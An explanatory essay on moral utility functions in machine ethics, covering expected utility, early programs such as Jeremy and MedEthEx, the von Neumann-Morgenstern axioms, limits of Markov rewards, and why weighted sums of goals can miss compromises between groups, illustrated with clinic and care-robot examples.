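# Utility functions in machine ethics: why a moral objective is hard to optimise and how conflicts between groups complicate it

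## What is a moral utility function for a machine?

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and moral philosophy. Its researchers try to build machines that take moral considerations into account when they act, whereas computer ethics studies how people ought to use computers. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) searched the literature for systems that had been built, or described in enough detail to build, and found 49 papers on 48 machines.

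A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome, or each whole history of events, a number, with higher numbers for better ones. It is a moral utility function when the designer means "better" in a moral sense. One way to give a machine ethics is to have it act to make that number as large as possible.

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine that maximises a moral utility function "has" an ethics. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe the philosopher James Moor's four-level scale. The lowest level is for machines that merely affect people, such as an assembly-line robot that takes over somebody's job. The second is for machines whose design keeps people safe without any moral premise in the software, such as an aircraft autopilot. The third is for machines that decide by moral premises in their program, including those that maximise a moral utility function. The top level is for agents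 who make moral judgements and can justify them, and so far only humans are on it. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions the notion of a machine "having an ethics", which means very little on a weak reading and, on a strong reading, requires artificial moral agents, which may not exist yet. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, avoids the dispute by asking only for behaviour that we would consider ethical in a human. On this account, the designer supplies the utility function and is responsible for that choice, and the agent tries to maximise it.

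### Expected utility and the terms around it

A machine seldom knows exactly what its action will lead to. Write P(s | a) for the probability of outcome s if the machine takes action a, and U(s) for the utility of that outcome. The expected utility of the action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s), summed over all outcomes s

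The decision rule is to choose the action a for which this sum is largest. Suppose a hospital's planning system can send a patient home today or keep her overnight. Going home has a 0.9 chance of a good outcome, with utility 10, and a 0.1 chance of a dangerous relapse, with utility −50, so its expected utility is 9 − 5 = 4. Staying overnight has a guaranteed utility of 5, so the system keeps her in. If the designer had rated the relapse at −30, going home would have had an expected utility of 9 − 3 = 6, and the system would have discharged her. The designer's judgement of how bad a relapse is can therefore change the decision even when the medical facts stay the same.

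Consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences alone, disagree about which consequences count. Some judge an act by its actual consequences. Others, as Bench-Capon notes, judge it by the consequences one could expect, given the probabilities. A machine that uses the formula to maximise expected utility applies the second standard. By that standard, a decision to discharge the patient may still have been right on the estimates available that morning, even if she relapses at home.

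A policy is a rule that says what the machine does in each situation, such as "discharge the patient when their temperature has been normal for a day". In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It receives a number at each step, called the reward, and gradually finds a policy that accumulates as much reward as possible. The objective is the quantity that designers build or train a system to maximise, whether they wrote it down as a utility function or let it emerge from rewards. A constraint is a limit that a choice must respect, however well it scores on the objective. If the ward has twelve beds, a plan that needs thirteen is ruled out.

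### Why designers turn to a single number

Planning software needs a way to compare options. In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, a paper that grew out of a 1991 workshop, Gips lists what a robot would need to reason about consequences: ways to describe the state of the world, generate possible actions, predict the situation each action would produce, and evaluate how good that situation is. Gips concedes that prediction is extremely difficult but places the system's ethics in the evaluation, which is the utility function.

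Utilitarianism seems to offer a ready-made moral utility function, and few other moral theories are as easy to express in code. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave the doctrine its classic form in the late eighteenth century, held that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Gips writes the general form of such schemes as Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the pleasure, happiness or good that person i receives and wᵢ is the weight given to that person. Bentham counted everyone equally, so in his version all the weights are the same.

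Reinforcement learning has made consequentialism more attractive in machine ethics. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) observes that designers who use rewards to instil ethical behaviour put numbers on the outcomes of actions, which tends to fit a consequentialist account of right and wrong. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) treats reinforcement learning as an implementation of hedonistic act utilitarianism, the view that each act should produce as much net pleasure as possible. It does so as a criticism, arguing that many old objections to utilitarianism recur as AI safety problems, including wrongly specified objectives and side effects on third parties. According to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey of research on fitting AI to human values, consequentialism and utilitarianism "have thrived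 under machine learning paradigms".

A learning system needs a numerical objective, but that objective does not have to be utilitarian. The system accumulates reward, which is a signal in a training procedure rather than anyone's happiness. Designers can attach that signal to anything they can detect, including obedience to a rule. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) argues that utility functions can express the preferences that rules define.

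There is also a moral argument for consequentialist machines. Reducing Suffering's essay *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* argues that a human agent may care about having a good will or clean hands, but the people a machine affects have reason to care only about what happens to them. The argument has force against designs that give the machine good intentions but produce bad results. However, it assumes that a broken promise or a violated right matters only through the harm that follows, which opponents of consequentialism dispute.

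### An early act-utilitarian program

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, report on one of the first attempts to put the idea into software. Their small program, Jeremy, implements hedonistic act utilitarianism with simplified inputs. Two of the three later called the theory "ideally suited to the task" in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011). The contents of a machine ethics symposium organised by AAAI, an association of AI researchers, also include a project for a mobile robot based on utilitarian principles (AAAI, 2005).

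The user of Jeremy entered a description of an action and the name of a person it would affect. The user then estimated how pleasant or unpleasant the effect would be, on a five-step scale from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and how likely it was, on a three-step scale. The user repeated this for every other person affected and every other action under consideration. Jeremy converted the five steps to 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 and the three likelihoods to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It then multiplied the two numbers for each person, added up the products for each action, and displayed the action with the highest total, or several actions if they tied.

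Suppose Ann and Ben both want a holiday off, and their manager can either give Ben the whole shift or split it between them.

| Action | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben works the whole shift | very pleasurable, very likely: 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | very displeasurable, somewhat likely: −2 × 0.5 = −1.0 | 0.6 |
| Ann and Ben split the shift | somewhat pleasurable, very likely: 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | somewhat displeasurable, not very likely: −1 × 0.2 = −0.2 | 0.6 |

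The totals are equal, so the program would return both actions as equally right. Ben bears far more under one of them, but the sum doesn't show who bears what.

Jeremy's input form also had no field for how long a pleasure lasts, although Bentham counted duration as well as intensity. Users entered one estimate and one likelihood for each person, so they could not describe an action that might either delight or hurt the same person. The full expected-utility formula can handle such cases. Jeremy automated only the last of the four parts on Gips's list, the evaluation, and a human still supplied the raw judgements. Anderson and colleagues claim that an ideal system of this kind might follow the theory better than people do, because it would calculate strictly, stay impartial and consider all possible actions. By their own account, this holds only if the machine gets the data a human would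 need, and Jeremy evaluated only actions that its user had thought of.

Their main objection to the program is moral. They write that the theory is consistent and complete, but that most ethicists think it clashes with intuition because it can allow one person's rights to be violated whenever this produces a higher total. For example, it could permit killing one person to save five. They therefore turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several duties, each of which can give way to a stronger one in a particular case. Their next program, MedEthEx, dealt with patients who refuse a treatment. It rated each option by how far it satisfied or violated three duties (to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy), and it learned from ethicists' verdicts which of two options should prevail. Four training cases were enough to cover all 18 possible cases of the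 dilemma. The result is neat, but the domain is very small and the training required cases on which the experts already agreed. Anderson and colleagues had considered giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the weighted ratings, but judged that such weights could not express how the duties relate to one another.

Developers of today's language models seldom write a moral utility function by hand. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. The objective is still a number to maximise, but the reward model learns it from many human judgements, and nobody can read it as a formula.

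### The clinic example

A small numerical example lets us compare rules for choosing. A planning system must choose one of three plans for running a clinic service for two districts, A with 80 people and B with 20. The table gives the benefit to an average resident of each district under each plan. The figures are certain, so the example involves no probabilities, and we assume for now that a point of benefit means the same in both districts.

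| Plan | Mean benefit per person in A (80 people) | Mean benefit per person in B (20 people) | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | 80 × 10 + 20 × 1 = 820 |
| Q | 8 | 3 | 80 × 8 + 20 × 3 = 700 |
| R | 6 | 6 | 80 × 6 + 20 × 6 = 600 |

An option is Pareto-optimal when no other option is better on one goal and at least as good on all the rest. Here the goals are the benefit to district A and the benefit to district B. Switching from any of the three plans to another helps one district and hurts the other, so all three are Pareto-optimal. A plan that gave 6 to A and 2 to B would not be, because Q is better for both.

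To choose among Pareto-optimal plans, the system needs a way to weigh one district's gain against the other's loss. A social welfare function is a formula that does this by combining the benefits of all persons or groups into one number. The utilitarian function is total welfare, the sum of everyone's benefit, and it ranks P highest. Compared with R, plan P gives each of A's 80 residents 4 more points, a gain of 320, and each of B's 20 residents 5 fewer, a loss of 100. Total welfare is therefore 820 under P and 600 under R, a difference of 220. P has the higher total even though each resident of B loses more than any resident of A gains, because A has four times as many residents.

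### Stating, optimising and deciding who counts

Choosing P from the table takes one line of code. In a real clinic service, the designer would face three difficulties, and solving any one of them would leave the other two unsolved.

Stating a moral objective for a machine means finding a number that represents what is morally at stake. Hibbard imagines a chief executive who tells a very capable AI to maximise profits. A human manager would weigh that instruction against norms such as "do not steal", but the machine would follow those norms only to the extent that breaking them lowered profits. If the instruction is "maximise pleasure" instead, the designer has to define pleasure. According to the essay from Reducing Suffering, nobody can do this for arbitrary beings without falling back on what those beings prefer. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) describes a corresponding shift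 from classical utilitarianism to preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy desires, but the designer then has to define "preference". The table in the clinic example starts with finished benefit scores, so somebody has already decided what counts as a benefit and how to score it.

Optimising means finding the action that scores highest, which a machine may be unable to do even if its objective is flawless. The clinic has three plans to compare, but a service that had to settle 30 separate yes-or-no questions would have more than a billion. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on how an agent should divide its confidence among moral theories, gives this growth in the number of actions as one reason to assume that no efficient implementation of utilitarianism exists. Its other reasons are the computation needed to predict effects under uncertainty and to predict them when other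 agents are also acting. Bentham offered his calculation as a standard for judging actions and, as Bench-Capon points out, did not expect people to run it before every moral judgement. Such a standard can be correct even if nobody can complete the calculation in time.

Someone also has to decide whose interests the objective counts, and how much. Total welfare gives each of the clinic's 100 residents a weight of one and everybody else a weight of zero, including a patient who travels in from a third district. Among the alternatives Gips describes, an egoist gives all the weight to himself, an altruist gives himself none, most people seem to favour those they know, and a designer concerned with justice could give more weight to the badly off. Gips also asks who counts as a person, and his candidates include strangers, people in terminal comas, whales and robots. Even if the list and the weights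 were settled, the designer would still face what Gips calls "a tremendous problem of measurement", which is how to predict different individuals' well-being in a way that allows the figures to be compared and added.

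## Can every moral view be written as a utility function?

A moral view ranks options as better, worse or equally good. A utility function must assign the options numbers that reproduce this ranking, and for some moral views no such numbers exist. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which rankings a utility function can represent.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

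The theorem is about lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as the hospital patient faces if she goes home. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give the four axioms in a form close to this:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
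- Continuity: if q lies between p and r in the ranking, then some mix of p and r is exactly as good as q.
- Independence: q is at least as good as r exactly when a mix of q with some third lottery is at least as good as the same mix of r with that lottery.

A ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value orders the lotteries the same way. The ranking also fixes the utilities, apart from their zero point and unit, which can vary as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. None of the axioms refers to pleasure or welfare, so a view about promises can satisfy them, just as utilitarianism can.

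People who think that some goods are incomparable reject completeness. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) cites the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that we cannot compare every pair of experiences, and Robert Aumann, who criticised the axiom in 1962. Hibbard argues that humans do make such comparisons when they have to, for instance when a society decides how much to spend on one person's health care. But a forced choice may not reveal a ranking that existed beforehand. A view that ranks options in a cycle violates transitivity, and can leave a machine with no best option.

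Absolute prohibitions conflict with continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues consider an outcome so bad that any lottery with a chance of it is worse than every safe lottery. Suppose p and q are safe lotteries and p is better. If p is mixed with any chance of the terrible outcome, the mix is worse than q. If the chance is zero, the mix is just p, which is better than q. So no mix is exactly as good as q, but continuity requires one.

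Independence is hard to reconcile with some ideas of fairness. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients who need it equally. Giving it to either patient is equally good, yet many people think tossing a coin is better than simply picking one. Independence implies that the coin toss is exactly as good as picking. The economist Peter Diamond raised an objection of this kind in 1967. A defender of the axiom can answer that "she gets the dose after a fair draw" and "she gets the dose because the doctor picked her" are different outcomes, with different utilities. This answers the objection, but if defenders may redescribe outcomes whenever a case seems to violate the axiom, the axiom no longer rules anything out.

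### Numbers for whole histories

Hibbard argues that a machine designer needs only completeness and transitivity. The outcomes he considers are histories, which are complete sequences of the machine's actions and observations. He claims that a utility function can represent any complete and transitive ranking of a countable set of histories. A set is countable if one could number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out.

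A standard construction shows why the claim is true. It gives history number n the weight 1/2ⁿ and defines the utility of a history as the sum of the weights of all histories ranked below it. If history k is better than history h, k's sum includes the weight of h and of everything below h, so k has the higher utility. The utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its histories, and a ranking by averages satisfies continuity and independence.

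A ranking of histories determines only the order of their utilities, while decisions under risk depend on the gaps between them. In the hospital example, rating the relapse less severely reversed the decision, although relapse was the worst outcome under both ratings. In the construction above, the gaps depend on the arbitrary order in which the histories are numbered. Hibbard makes his claim on the condition that we are satisfied to derive preferences between lotteries from preferences between outcomes. This condition is demanding for a moral view that includes principles about risk.

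Utilities of whole histories may also give a machine very little guidance. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, the utility of one history places no limit on the utility of another, even if the two overlap almost completely. If ten different events can happen at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ histories, and a designer would have to rate each of them separately.

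They therefore add an axiom called memorylessness, by which past events do not affect which continuation is better. Together with the four older axioms it gives utilities a simple form:

u(e, then τ) = r(e) + γ(e) × u(τ)

Here e is the next event, τ is everything that follows, r(e) is a reward for the event and γ(e) is a multiplier on the future. The designer now needs ten rewards and ten multipliers. But memorylessness is a questionable moral assumption, because a promise made yesterday, a debt of gratitude or an earlier injury can change what it is best to do today.

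### Duties and prohibitions as utilities

A designer can write duties as a utility function by counting the agent's acts as part of the outcome, even though duties concern what an agent does rather than what results. Hibbard proposes giving each history a utility based on how many rules the agent breaks and how severely. He sees this as an advantage over a plain list of rules, because the agent can still use the utilities to choose when every available action breaks some rule.

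In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (2016), Greene, Rossi and colleagues describe a similar scheme of weighted goals. Each goal is a statement that is true or false of an option, and the option's utility depends on the weights of the goals it violates. They point out that a rule such as "don't lie" is not stated in terms of the machine's movements, so the machine must first work out which acts of communication would be lies. They also point out that a simple sum assumes that the considerations do not interact, which is often false. Telling a relative about a patient's diagnosis may be wrong without the patient's consent and right with it, so disclosure cannot have one fixed score that applies in both cases. The designer can add a term for the combination, but each such term is another number to choose. Relatedly, Bench-Capon thinks that nobody can foresee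 all the exceptions to a rule, just as nobody can foresee all the consequences of an action.

Philosophers call rewriting a theory this way "consequentialising". James Dreier argued in a 1993 article that we can present moral theories in general as instructions to bring about the best outcome, provided that the ranking of outcomes may differ from one agent to another. This proviso allows a utility function to represent a strict prohibition on killing. Suppose a machine could kill one person to prevent five killings by others. It will kill if its utility function counts all killings equally, because one is fewer than five, but it will refrain, as the prohibition requires, if the function counts only the machine's own killings.

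Hibbard's proposal has this second form, since it counts the rules that the agent itself breaks. It still fails when the machine can avoid breaking a rule twice tomorrow by breaking it once today. The utility function ranks one breach over the whole history above two, so the machine breaks the rule today, whereas a strict prohibition forbids today's breach regardless. To reproduce the prohibition, the designer would have to make today's breach count for more than tomorrow's and then reverse this tomorrow, so the machine would need a new utility function at every moment.

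In "Consequentialize This" (2011), Campbell Brown objects that if every moral theory were a form of consequentialism, the word would have no content. His conditions for a consequentialist theory include that it uses one ranking for all agents and never leaves an agent with only wrong options. On his definition, several kinds of theory cannot be consequentialised.

Much of this dispute is about what to call a theory, and a designer can give a machine its own ranking whatever philosophers call it. Brown's condition on dilemmas matters more in practice. A machine that maximises a number can always find a top-scoring option among finitely many. If someone thinks all the options are wrong, the function can reproduce their choice of the least bad one, but the score alone does not record that this option is wrong.

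### Why strict priority over continuous goals has no utility function

Lexical priority is an ordering in which no gain on a lower goal makes up for any loss on a higher one. Suppose a care robot must rank options by safety and use comfort only to break ties, and both can take any value between 0 and 1. No utility function represents this ordering, even when the outcome of every option is certain.

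To see why, suppose such a function, U(safety, comfort), exists, and pick a safety level s. More comfort is better at equal safety, so U(s, 1) is higher than U(s, 0), and the two values mark the ends of an interval on the number line. Now pick a higher safety level t. Even with no comfort, t is better than s with full comfort, so U(t, 0) is higher than U(s, 1), and the interval for t lies entirely above the interval for s. Every safety level therefore has an interval that overlaps with no other.

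Every interval on the number line contains a fraction (a number such as 3/7), so we can choose one from each safety level's interval. Since the intervals do not overlap, different safety levels get different fractions. We can number the fractions 1, 2, 3 and so on, but Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that we cannot number all the values between 0 and 1 this way. There are therefore more safety levels than fractions, so the function U cannot exist.

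The proof is consistent with Hibbard's claim, which covers only outcomes that one can number. Lexical priority can still be expressed mathematically. Shakerinava and colleagues cite a theorem, published by Melvin Hausner in 1954, that any ranking satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence has a utility in the form of a list of numbers, even if the ranking violates continuity. One compares two lists entry by entry, and the first difference decides which ranks higher. For the care robot, the list is (safety, comfort).

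With a finite number of options, a large enough weight can reproduce lexical priority. If district B has lexical priority in the clinic example, the plans rank R, then Q, then P. Let each plan's score be A's mean benefit plus w times B's. The smallest difference between plans in B's benefit is 2 and the largest difference in A's is 4, so any w above 4 ÷ 2 = 2 is certain to preserve this ranking. With w = 3, the scores are 24 for R, 17 for Q and 13 for P. If two plans differed by only 0.001 in B's benefit and by 4 in A's, w would have to exceed 4,000. On a continuous scale there is no smallest difference, so no weight is large enough. Under risk, even a huge weight allows a small chance of violating the priority in return for a sufficient gain.

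### What step-by-step rewards can express

Standard reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend on the current situation and action, not on what came before. A discount usually makes later rewards count for less. Many researchers accept the "reward hypothesis", the idea that any goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this idea mathematically in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagined a designer who must convey a task to a learning agent through rewards alone. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of fixed-length sequences of situations and actions. Either ranking may leave some pairs uncompared. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can convey in some environments.

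In one of their examples, Bob may move left, right, up or down on a grid, as long as he always moves in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no Markov reward can rank all four above every policy that mixes directions.

They also found efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward when one exists and report when none does. In small environments, most with four situations and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. We can infer little from random sets about how often a real moral task would fail, but the results do show that failures are not confined to a few contrived cases.

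### Treating two people alike

The grid has a close moral counterpart. A machine meets a person from group A and then a person from group B. It can use method x or method y to treat each person, say an interview or a written form. The methods are equally good, but the machine must use the same one for both people, so the sequences (x, x) and (y, y) should score higher than (x, y) and (y, x).

Suppose each meeting earns a reward that depends only on the person's group and the method, and the score is the sum of the two rewards. The scores of (x, x) and (y, y) add up to the sum of all four possible rewards: A by x, A by y, B by x and B by y. So do the scores of (x, y) and (y, x). If both equal treatments score M, the unequal ones sum to 2M, so at least one of them must score M or more. No choice of rewards therefore makes both equal treatments score higher than both unequal ones. Discounting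 the second meeting does not help, because it changes both totals equally.

The designer could try to avoid the problem by rewarding x with 1 and y with 0, but the machine would then treat both people alike only as a side effect of preferring interviews. When it can interview both, (x, x) scores 2 and is the unique best sequence. If the interviewer has time for only one person, an unequal treatment scores 1 and (y, y) scores 0, so the machine interviews one person and hands the other a form.

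This moral view does have a utility function over whole histories, which assigns 1 to equal treatment, 0 to unequal treatment, and averages to lotteries. It satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms but not a fifth, temporal γ-indifference, where γ is the discount. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), by Michael Bowling and colleagues, identified this fifth axiom. As Abel and Ho report the result, a Markov reward can represent a preference over policies if and only if the preference satisfies all five.

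With no discount, the fifth axiom requires indifference between two coin tosses in our example. In the first, if the coin lands heads, the machine uses x for A and then x for B. If it lands tails, the machine meets only B and uses y. In the second, heads leads to x for A and then y for B, and tails leads to x for B alone. Both tosses offer the same treatments with the same probabilities. Someone who cares about equal treatment will prefer the first toss, because only the second can lead to unequal treatment, and this preference violates the axiom.

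Adding memory solves the problem. If the machine's description of the second meeting includes the method it used at the first, the reward can be 1 when it uses that method again and 0 when it does not. Both equal treatments then score 1 and both unequal ones score 0. Researchers have generalised this device in "reward machines", which keep a small record of past events and base the reward on it. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a case with two situations and two actions in which a reward machine can produce a ranking of the four policies that no Markov reward can.

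The number of situations the machine must distinguish depends on what the moral view requires it to remember. Here it is a single yes-or-no fact, which doubles the number of situations at the second meeting. If the machine meets 20 people, there are 2²⁰ possible records of how it treated them, more than a million. If only the rate of interviews in each group matters, and ten people come from each group, two counts are enough, and at the end of the day they have 11 × 11 = 121 possible combinations. The designer must decide in advance which facts about the past are morally relevant, because a learner needs experience of the situations that the record distinguishes. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the entire past are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows with their length.

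### Several goals, caution and possibilities

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied three wider classes of task. They count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks all policies correctly. Under a weaker standard, where the reward only has to make one desired policy optimal, a Markov reward exists for any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. They defend the stricter standard by arguing that learning systems in complex environments seldom find the optimal policy, so the ranking of suboptimal policies matters too.

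In the class with several goals, they proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce only rankings that correspond to a weighted sum of the goals. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes lexical priority, maximin (which ranks options by how the worst-off party does) and maximising one goal subject to a minimum on another. For example, suppose one action gives 10 to A and 0 to B, and another gives 0 to A and 10 to B. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives A and B an expected 5 each, so maximin prefers the coin toss to either action, which would leave one party with 0. A weighted sum can never rank a random choice between two actions above both of them.

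A moral view can have several goals and still be written as a utility function. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), which discusses the drives of living organisms, notes that a fixed formula can merge many drives into one number. If the weights on those drives change with circumstances, the description of the situation can include them. But the paper also cites a 2022 proof by Miura that multidimensional rewards can express strictly more than one-dimensional rewards.

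Their second class is caution about risk. A designer may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the gamble has the higher average, 5.5. Economists model this by applying a curve to the total, so that each further unit adds less. Skalse and Abate proved that no Markov reward adds up to these curved totals, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more, as it almost always is in practice. The result covers all conceivable sequences of events. If situations never recur in a particular environment, a designer who knows that environment in detail can sometimes build a suitable reward, but it may produce different behaviour elsewhere.

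The remaining class, which they call modal tasks, concerns what the machine could do as well as what it does. Their example is the instruction that it should always be able to return to its starting point. A comparable moral instruction is that a care robot must never leave a patient unable to call for help, whether or not the patient ever calls. A designer who knows the environment can work out which situations meet the condition and reward them accordingly. But except in trivial cases, no single ordinary reward expresses such a task in every environment, and designers often use reinforcement learning because they do not know the environment.

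A machine may still be able to do these tasks. Skalse and Abate list existing algorithms for directly pursuing lexical priorities, constraints, risk-averse goals and some modal goals. Abel and Ho describe other ways of writing goals that can express more than Markov rewards, including temporal logic (formulas about the order of events) and small programs that generate rewards. Markov rewards remain the usual choice partly because they suit dynamic programming, which computes the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it.

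## Why can a weighted sum of moral goals miss the best compromise?

A designer who wants one reward to cover several goals usually gives each goal a fixed weight and adds up the results. Skalse and Abate's theorem implies that a single Markov reward can combine goals in few other ways. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018), Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues argue against this practice. They observe that moral, legal and safety frameworks all contain several factors that can conflict. A nurse, for example, has a duty to help a patient and a duty to respect the patient's refusal of treatment. If a designer adds such factors together, the machine's behaviour depends on the scales used to measure them, and it may never choose some acceptable compromises, whatever the weights.

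Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, surveyed the main systems that reason explicitly about ethics and found that all of them allow for several ethical considerations at once. Among them were small robots that simulate the results of each possible move. The robots score each move by how close it brings people to danger, the robot itself to danger, and the robot to its goal. They then choose the move with the highest weighted sum of these scores.

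Scales matter because a weight multiplies a goal's score, whatever its units. Suppose a care robot scores a patient's compliance with treatment and her autonomy from 0 to 10 each, with equal weights. If a programmer later records compliance as a percentage, it counts for ten times as much, and the robot starts to override refusals it used to accept, even though nobody has changed their mind about the patient's rights. The programmer can undo this by dividing the compliance weight by ten. But the original weights already assumed that a point of compliance was worth a point of autonomy, and no measurement can confirm that.

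### A care robot with five actions

Vamplew and colleagues use a care robot of this kind to show how a weighted sum can miss compromises. The robot has five possible actions, which trade compliance against autonomy, and three of them are never the best choice, whatever the weights. The table shows the same pattern with made-up actions and scores.

| Action when the patient refuses her medicine | Compliance | Autonomy | Weighted sum, 0.5 each |
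|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Remind her an hour later | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Explain the risks and ask again | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Ask her daughter to persuade her | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Hide the medicine in her food | 10 | 0 | 5 |

All five actions are Pareto-optimal. Let w be the weight on compliance and 1 − w the weight on autonomy. Hiding the medicine then scores 10w and accepting the refusal scores 10(1 − w). The two entries for each middle action add up to 9, so its weighted sum is at most nine-tenths of the larger of those two scores. The robot therefore never chooses a middle action. It accepts every refusal when w is below 0.5 and hides the medicine when w is above 0.5. Many nurses would explain the risks and ask again, but no value of w makes the robot do this.

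### Why no weights select plan Q

The goals can also be the interests of different people. Vamplew et al. (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the argument to stakeholders who want different things, as the two districts in the clinic example do. Let w now be the weight on A's mean benefit and 1 − w the weight on B's. The three plans score:

P: 10w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 9w

Q: 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w

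R: 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6

P beats Q when 4w is more than 2, which means w is above 0.5. R beats Q when 5w is less than 3, which means w is below 0.6. Every possible w is above 0.5 or below 0.6, so Q always loses to P, R or both.

P and R tie when w is 5/9, or about 0.56. Maximising total welfare means setting w to 0.8, A's share of the population, which makes P the best option. If a designer thinks this is too hard on B and gradually lowers w, P remains the best option until w falls below 5/9. Then B's benefit jumps from 1 to 6 and A's falls from 10 to 6.

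Someone could have a good reason to want Q. Suppose 3 is the lowest score at which a district has a doctor on call at night. Q gives B a doctor on call, and total welfare is 700 under Q compared with 600 under R.

To see what has gone wrong, we can plot each plan as a point on a graph, with A's benefit on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. To maximise the sum, we move the line away from zero, without turning it, as far as it can go while still touching a plan. It always stops on the outer side of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the points. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, state the general rule that the results all lie on this hull, however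 many weights a designer tries.

P and R are on the outer side, joined by a straight edge. At the point on this edge where A gets 8, B gets 3.5. Q also gives A 8 but gives B only 3, so it lies behind the edge and the line never stops there. If Q gave B 4, it would lie beyond the edge and would be the best plan for every w between 0.5 and 0.6.

### Tossing a coin between the extremes

Defenders of weighted sums can reply that nothing is lost by passing over Q if the planner may choose between P and R at random. With a fair coin, A can expect (10 + 6) ÷ 2 = 8 and B can expect (1 + 6) ÷ 2 = 3.5, which is as good as Q for A and better for B. If P has a 55 per cent chance instead, A can expect 8.2 and B 3.25, so both districts do better than under Q. The same is true of any option behind the edge, because some lottery between plans on the edge offers more of every goal on average.

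A weighted sum never ranks a random choice between two plans, such as a coin toss, above both plans, so a designer who wants the coin toss has to add it as a separate instruction.

The larger difficulty is that neither district actually receives the expected benefit. After the toss, B has either 1 or 6 and A has either 10 or 6, so neither gets the compromise. If the decision is where to put a building, the losing district may live with the result for decades. In the earlier case of two patients and one dose, a coin toss seemed fairer than picking a patient, but nobody could divide the dose. Here the planner could choose a middle course instead of gambling.

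Repeating the toss every month helps only if good months make up for bad ones. That may be a reasonable assumption for waiting times, but not for a diabetic in B who cannot get insulin in a month when P comes up. Singh and colleagues similarly argue that when a learning agent performs a task over many separate runs, called episodes, good conduct in one episode does not undo harm done in another.

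They distinguish two ways of applying a formula u to an uncertain result. One can average the benefits and then apply u, or apply u to each possible result and then average. Suppose u equals A's benefit if B gets at least 3, and 0 otherwise. For the fair coin the two methods give:

utility of the average: u(8, 3.5) = 8

average of the utility: 0.5 × u(10, 1) + 0.5 × u(6, 6) = 0 + 3 = 3

Q scores 8 by either method. The coin also scores 8 by the first method, and the 55 per cent lottery scores slightly more, at 8.2, but both score far below Q by the second. The two methods always agree for a weighted sum, so a designer who uses only weighted sums never has to choose between them. The reply from coin-tossing therefore succeeds only if averages are all that matter morally, regardless of what happens to people in each case.

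The second method is ordinary expected utility. A machine that maximises the average of u still maximises a single number, and it chooses Q. So Vamplew and colleagues' argument counts against adding up goals with fixed weights, but not against utility functions in general.

### Thresholds, minimums and their price

Vamplew and colleagues propose replacing the weighted sum with non-linear formulas. One kind sets a threshold that a goal must reach before the others count. If B must get at least 3 and the planner then maximises A's benefit, the planner chooses Q. This rule needs no exchange rate between the two goals, because 3 is a point on B's own scale. The planner would still choose Q if A's benefit were recorded in different units. But someone has to justify setting the threshold at 3. At 3.1, the planner would have to choose R, which gives each resident of A two points less than Q does.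 A designer can also enforce a threshold as a constraint.

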